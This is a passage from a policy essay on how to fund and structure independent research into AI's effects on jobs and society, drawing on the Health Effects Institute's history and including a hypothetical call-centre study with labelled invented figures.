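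The source of the money can also affect access to the data. Applicants under Article 40 must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds their project and commit to publishing their results, according to Weller's talk and *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator HAKOM. A scholar with an OpenAI grant might struggle to convince a regulator that she was independent enough to see ChatGPT's records. She would have a much better case if the same money had reached her through a levy.

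## What design would give the findings influence?

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is the closest working model of a research body that an industry helps to pay for but does not run. Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have funded it together since 1980 to study how air pollution affects health. Its rules on money, committees and publication would suit research on the effects of AI. But its studies take years and nobody has to respond to its findings, so a body for AI would also need to work much faster and have a rule requiring a response to its findings.

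### An institute founded on distrust

In 1977 Congress made vehicle makers responsible for testing whether their emissions harmed people's health. The companies and the EPA were already on bad terms, and each side produced research to defend its own position. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, a talk he gave as president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), Greenbaum (2022) recalled that the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives eventually agreed there had to be a better way. Archibald Cox, the lawyer who had investigated President Nixon over Watergate, chaired the resulting institute, HEI, for its first 21 years.

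Greenbaum had explained the design to a House subcommittee a decade earlier, in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (2012). The EPA and industry share the core costs. Both must approve the board's members, none of whom may currently work for a sponsor. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee invites proposals, chooses the studies and oversees them. The Review Committee, whose members took no part in the study, examines the results and writes a commentary on what they mean. The sponsors help set priorities every five years but have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing a study.

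HEI publishes every report free of charge, whether or not the scientists found harm. The scientists may also publish in journals, but they must give HEI a full account of every analysis they ran. HEI takes no positions on policy, because its board worried that people would see later findings as a defence of its earlier opinions.

Separate review is cheap. The Health Effects Institute's (2025) accounts show that it spent about $403,000 on review in the year to June 2025, or 8 cents for each dollar it spent on the studies. The Center for Public Integrity's *Big Oil, Bad Air* describes a looser arrangement at TERA, a firm that assesses chemical risks, where clients, regulators and peer reviewers often overlap.

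HEI has since used the same structure for research on oil and gas drilling, as HEI Energy explains. It also expects to assess the pollution and other exposures associated with data centres.

### The Six Cities dispute

In 1993, Harvard researchers who had followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities reported that people in the most polluted city were 26 per cent more likely to die early than people in the least polluted. The researchers mainly blamed fine particles from burning fuel. The EPA relied on this study and many others when it drew up the first limits on such particles. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality.

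According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012), protesters in white lab coats confronted Douglas Dockery, one of the lead researchers, on his way to testify to Congress in 1997. As a compromise, the team then gave HEI a warehouse full of records. A panel appointed by HEI reanalysed them and largely confirmed the original findings in 2000. The panel also went beyond Harvard's calculations, finding that better-educated people faced less risk and that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths.

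HEI could settle this dispute because the companies helped pay for it and the participants' records stayed private. But the reanalysis took three years, and President Clinton approved the limits in 1997 without waiting for it. It was still useful, because opponents fought the limits in court for several years and the EPA did not decide which areas were violating them until 2004.

### Critics and a shrinking grant

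John Graham, a risk specialist who was at Harvard during the dispute, welcomed the decision to give the data to HEI. Fifteen years later he still thought everyone should be able to see the data, since governments around the world were basing multibillion-dollar decisions on the findings.

HEI has also had trouble staying relevant. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), an early review for Congress, reports that EPA and industry officials considered HEI's work credible and objective. But the EPA rated "at least 44 percent" of it as highly relevant to current policy, and GAO recommended more open dialogue between HEI and the EPA.

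Greenbaum told Congress that HEI should not exclude good scientists just because industry or the EPA had once funded them. Critics of industry money might dislike this rule, but it is reasonable in a field with few experts. A body for AI would need to publish its committee members' past funding, however, because so many computer scientists have taken money from technology companies.

HEI's current difficulty is an imbalance between its sponsors. The EPA's grants for its main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry gave $5.3 million, about 70 per cent of their combined funding. HEI's net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years.

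Timing may explain some of the fall in grants, and the EPA also paid HEI $5.1 million for energy research. But the agency's new grant is smaller too. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists it as $15 million over five years from September 2025. The previous commitment was $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

### Money that outlasts an unwelcome result

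A sponsor who can stop paying next year can punish researchers for a finding without commenting on it. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) reduces that risk by working to five-year plans and by having 19 vehicle and engine makers as core sponsors, so that it could survive the loss of any one of them. Sharing costs also appeals to the sponsors. In 1986, for example, the EPA was getting $2 of research for each federal dollar.

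HEI's accounts are also the best evidence against relying on this arrangement. If the EPA keeps cutting its share, HEI will become the industry-funded body its founders wanted to avoid. An AI institute would face the same risk, because a government that promotes AI or is in a dispute with a developer might stop paying its half.

Developers could instead pay in advance, so that no executive could take the money back after an embarrassing study. Anthropic's $200 million research fund would cover HEI's spending at its 2025 level for more than 12 years. Invested as an endowment earning 4 per cent, it would provide $8 million a year indefinitely, about half of what HEI spends.

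But an endowed body is also hard to close if its work is poor, and $8 million a year would not pay for the large field trials that Anthropic wants. Ten years of funding, with an outside evaluation in the seventh year, would give researchers security without protecting a failing body for ever.

### Who asks the questions

People who propose a question are more likely to read the answer, but they can also avoid awkward subjects, as committee chairmen could at the Office of Technology Assessment. The Health Effects Institute's independent committee prevents this, but the EPA's ratings suggest that it also makes the research somewhat less relevant.

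Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists recommends "boundary spanning", in which people follow both research and policy and work out what evidence would be useful and when. HEI does something similar, and in the year to June 2025 it spent $2.1 million on publishing and communicating its science, almost half as much as it spent on the studies themselves. An AI fund that budgets only for grants will probably, like the genome programme, produce good articles that few officials read.

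One workable rule would let developers, trade unions, employers and state officials propose questions, have an independent committee choose among them, and reserve about a third of the budget for subjects that none of these groups had proposed. Some studies funded from that reserve would have no obvious user, but without it, questions such as whether a popular feature should exist might go unasked.

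The committee's members also need fixed terms. The director of the genome programme could dismiss at will the advisers who were examining his project, as Hanna notes, so they were in a weak position when they disagreed with him.

### Data and publication

HEI's contracts entitle it to all the data behind any study it funds. The Six Cities reanalysis shows how similar access could work for chatbot conversations, which are at least as private as health records. An outside body could examine the conversations under strict conditions and publish only its methods and results. Graham's objection would still apply, because everyone else would have to trust that body.

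Congress tried the opposite approach in 1999, after Senator Richard Shelby added a sentence to a budget bill that let anyone request the data behind federally funded university research. Dockery, of the Harvard team, called the rule an assault on universities because it did not cover privately funded studies, but his colleague James Ware thought taxpayers were entitled to see what they had paid for. Such a rule should not apply to conversations in which people describe their illnesses and marriages.

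Researchers with access to a developer's records also need to know what to ask for, as Meta's academic partners discovered, so the contract should require the developer to list everything it records. It should also state the only reasons the company may remove material from a report, and let someone outside the company settle disputes. METR had no outside arbiter when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report.

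These terms require a secure computer system, privacy lawyers and a good deal of the developer's time, and some companies would refuse to sign. Where researchers have a legal right to data, as they now do for some services in the EU, a developer's refusal matters less.

HEI's rule that it publishes everything protects against the best-documented funder effect, in which sponsored drug studies reached more favorable conclusions than their data supported. The rule also slows HEI down. At the end of 2025, more than half of its unfinished studies were already in review. The AI body could publish a short report with the reviewers' main reservations within weeks, and the full analysis later.

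### A duty to respond

HEI has no power over what the EPA does with its research. In January 2026 the agency decided to stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). HEI's findings may be as sound as ever, but they will count for less in the agency's economic analysis.

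Two reports by a presidential commission on medical ethics in the early 1980s suggest that it helps to direct a finding to a specific body. One recommended that an existing committee at the National Institutes of Health review gene therapy. Hanna reports that the committee accepted in April 1983 and had adopted guidance for researchers by 1986. The other report, on genetic screening, identified the right problems but had little effect for years, until the discovery of the cystic fibrosis gene revived the debate. The comparison is imperfect, because the Institutes could control gene therapy experiments more easily than how doctors and insurers used tests.

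American transport law goes further. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot make rules. When it sends the transport secretary a recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, some or none of it. Federal agencies have a similar duty to answer GAO's recommendations, but by early 2025 they had carried out fewer than half of those from GAO's science team. So a duty to reply doesn't guarantee action, but without it Congress could not have known about the shortfall.

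For AI, the duty could require a named executive or official to state within 30 days whether she will take the suggested action, deal with the problem in another way, or do nothing, and to publish her reasons. The body could demand an answer only when a finding met a test agreed in advance, so that executives didn't have to reply to every paper.

Such a duty can fail in several ways. In England and Wales, coroners can require an organisation to explain within 56 days how it will prevent further deaths, but there is no fine for ignoring them, and many replies have come late or not at all. A company could let its lawyers write replies with no substance. A developer that knows a bad finding will force it to answer in public has a stronger reason to keep anyone from asking the question, so the committee that chooses the questions must be independent.

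The main risk to the developer is legal. If an executive writes that she has read the evidence of harm and will release the product anyway, a court may later see the letter. Companies will resist the duty for this reason, but the same risk would make an executive take the finding seriously. The duty would not have prevented the EPA's decision, however, since the agency could have given its reasons and gone ahead.

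### In time for a release

Slowness is HEI's greatest weakness as a template for AI. HEI set up its energy programme before 2020, but the programme published its first research reports only in 2025. An AI developer may replace a model several times in five years.

A body has the most influence if a model's release depends on its work, as the balloon flight in Britain's geoengineering project depended on the review panel. Such a condition is harder to justify for research on jobs, because employers decide how to use a model only after its release. Any earlier study is a forecast, and forecasts about AI and jobs have been poor. But before the release, researchers can record how many people do the work that the model might affect, a baseline they need to measure any later change.

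Delaying a release is also expensive. If a new model brought in a hypothetical $50 million a week, a four-week delay would postpone $200 million of revenue, as much as Anthropic's whole research fund. A rival that didn't wait might take some customers permanently. The study should therefore run during the weeks a developer already spends on safety tests.

Governments are unlikely to delay a model's release because of job losses. Kate Kohn of the Federation of American Scientists describes a draft bill that AI companies' lobbyists have been offering to Congress. It would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Ordinary job losses would probably not qualify.

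### People who would defend it

The OTA did careful work, but members of Congress could manage without it. HEI's sponsors want it to exist because a company planning its engines for the next decade benefits from health research that its regulator will also accept. Their support may have helped HEI in 2025. The government's record of the new grant links it to the goal of "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs", an odd reason to fund health research unless the car industry valued it.

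An institute for AI would have to earn this support from people affected by AI, not only from developers. It could publish monthly hiring figures that unions, employers and state labour departments rely on in their own work, so that all of them would complain if the figures stopped.

Regular services take staff away from longer studies, and any group that defends the institute will expect something in return. Employers would stop trusting it if unions were its only supporters, much as some Republicans came to see the OTA as the Democrats' office.

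### Four possible homes

These choices pull against each other, so it matters where the research takes place. The table compares typical cases.

| Home | Access to developers' data | Time to an answer | Main reason for distrust | How it might end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Almost complete | Days or weeks | The developer pays and can dismiss its staff | A reorganisation |
| Arm's-length fund | Whatever the developer offers | A year or more | The developer may still choose the topics | The money runs out |
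| Industry-and-government institute | Whatever the contracts guarantee | Years at HEI, though short studies could take weeks | Both sponsors may want AI to spread quickly | One side stops paying |
| Legislative office | Little, unless legislators demand it | Weeks to two years | It may seem to belong to one party | A budget vote |

An in-house team knows the most but has the least credibility with outsiders, while a legislative office has the opposite problem. The institute is the best compromise if each participating developer also keeps a few staff who know its records and can explain them. The contract would have to protect those employees, given Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI.

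### A worked example: call centres

In this hypothetical example, all the figures except one salary estimate are invented. A developer plans to release a voice model that can handle customers' calls without human help. A union asks whether the model will displace the 100,000 people who work in a state's call centres. The question goes to an institute funded by several developers and the state, which have all signed a contract containing the rules above.

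The institute asks the developer for the share of test calls that the model completed on its own, by type of call, and the planned price per minute. It also asks for the monthly minutes that each business customer uses after the release, with code names in place of company names. It asks 80 call centre companies how many people they employ, hire and lose each month.

| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
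| 0 | The developer announces that it will release the model in week 12 |
| 1 | The institute accepts the question and names the people who must respond |
| 3 | The developer and the call centres deliver their first data |
| 7 | The developer gets five working days to point out errors and private information, while the review committee checks the draft |
| 9 | The institute publishes its forecast and a baseline |
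| 11 | The developer's chief executive and the state's labour commissioner answer the forecast |
| 12 | The developer releases the model |
| 25, 38, 51 and 64 | The institute compares companies that use the model with those that don't |

Suppose the tests suggest that the model could take over 30 per cent of calls, and that companies employing 40 per cent of the staff will adopt it within a year. The work at risk is then

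100,000 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 12,000 jobs.

The actual job loss could be smaller if cheaper calls led companies to offer more of them. It could also be hard to detect. If 30 per cent of call centre staff leave in a normal year, the companies that adopt the model would lose 12,000 of their 40,000 workers anyway. They could cut all 12,000 jobs by not replacing those workers, with no change in the layoff figures. The institute therefore tracks the number of employees.

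It must also decide how large a difference should require a response. Suppose 40 companies adopt the model and 40 don't, and each company's staff numbers typically vary by about 8 percentage points a quarter for unrelated reasons. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.8 points between the groups. The table shows how often two possible triggers would work at any one check.

| Trigger: extra fall in staff over a quarter | False alarm if the model has no effect | Detects a true fall of 4 points | Detects a true fall of 7.5 points |
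|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5% | 71% | 99% |
| 5 points | 0.3% | 29% | 92% |

A steady loss of 12,000 jobs over the year would mean a fall of 7.5 points a quarter at the companies that adopt the model, so either trigger would probably catch it. The lower trigger is better here. It would have about a one in six chance of at least one false alarm over four checks, but a false alarm would only oblige two people to write a public letter. If the trigger automatically stopped sales, the higher one would be safer.

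In week 38 the gap reaches 6 points. The chief executive and the commissioner each have four weeks to answer. The chief executive controls how quickly the product spreads and could require customers to give their staff notice before using it. The commissioner, who controls retraining and help finding work, replies in the third week and launches a scheme her department had prepared after the forecast.

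The chief executive misses his deadline. The institute announces this the next day, and under the contract the developer may not sell the voice product to new call centre customers until he replies. He can lift the ban even by replying that the company will do nothing, as long as he gives reasons. Because the penalty is only for failing to reply, the institute never gets to decide what the company should do.

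Neither side has a reason to stall. If the developer delivers its data ten days late, the release moves back ten days, and if the institute is late, the release goes ahead without a forecast.

The chief executive might eventually answer that customers use the model only when every human agent is busy, even though the usage records show otherwise. The institute would then publish the totals, the developer would lose a deposit that pays for further studies, and he would have to answer again. The institute might also discover, by week 51, that two large companies in its sample had merely moved staff to another state. It would have to correct the finding as prominently as it had announced it, and the review committee would explain the mistake. The commissioner could then close her scheme, having lost some money.

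Five staff working on this for 64 weeks would cost about $1.4 million at GAO's average cost per employee. The plan's weakest point is the call centres, which have not signed anything. Those cutting the most jobs would have the most reason to withhold their figures, so the result could look reassuring. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the US Labor Department. That would help, although it would miss jobs that disappear because companies stop hiring.

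The contract would not bind a developer that refused to join, and it would not show what happened in call centres abroad. Companies may also adopt the model because they are already shrinking, so the institute would have to check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the release.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The closest existing example in AI focuses on children rather than jobs. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit best known for rating films, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in 2026 with $20 million a year, more than HEI spends. Its funders include Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that Common Sense says the funders will have no say in the research.

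The new institute's staff will try to provoke harmful replies from chatbots, publish guides for parents and write safety tests that companies can adopt. The institute does well on several of the choices above. Its researchers can test public chatbots without company records, so companies can't obstruct that work by withholding them. The institute planned to publish its first research in the month it launched. It also has many likely defenders, since Common Sense says its platforms have 150 million users a month.

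Testing chatbots with invented accounts cannot show how often real teenagers receive bad advice, which only the companies' records could reveal. The funders don't appear to have promised to respond to the findings or to fund the work for a fixed number of years.

The institute expects ratings to work as they did for cars, where poor crash test results embarrassed manufacturers into improving their products. That could well work for products that parents choose for their children. It would do much less for a call centre worker, because her employer chooses the model and may like it because it replaces her. Car safety also had funders with a stake in the outcome, since the insurers who pay for America's best-known crash tests save money when fewer people are hurt. Nobody who funds research on AI and jobs has such a direct interest in preventing job losses.

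The main public proposal is to rebuild the OTA. Goldman wants the new office to have regular users from the start, and its answers would reach people who can pass laws. But Mark Takano's bill sets a two-week deadline, and the call centre study needs longer than that just to obtain its first data. Congress could fix this by paying for HEI-style contracts with developers, so that the office would already have the data when it received a question. Legislators would also have no more duty to respond than they had in 1995. Congress could fix that cheaply by requiring the chairman who requested a study to state publicly, within 60 days, what the committee will do about it.
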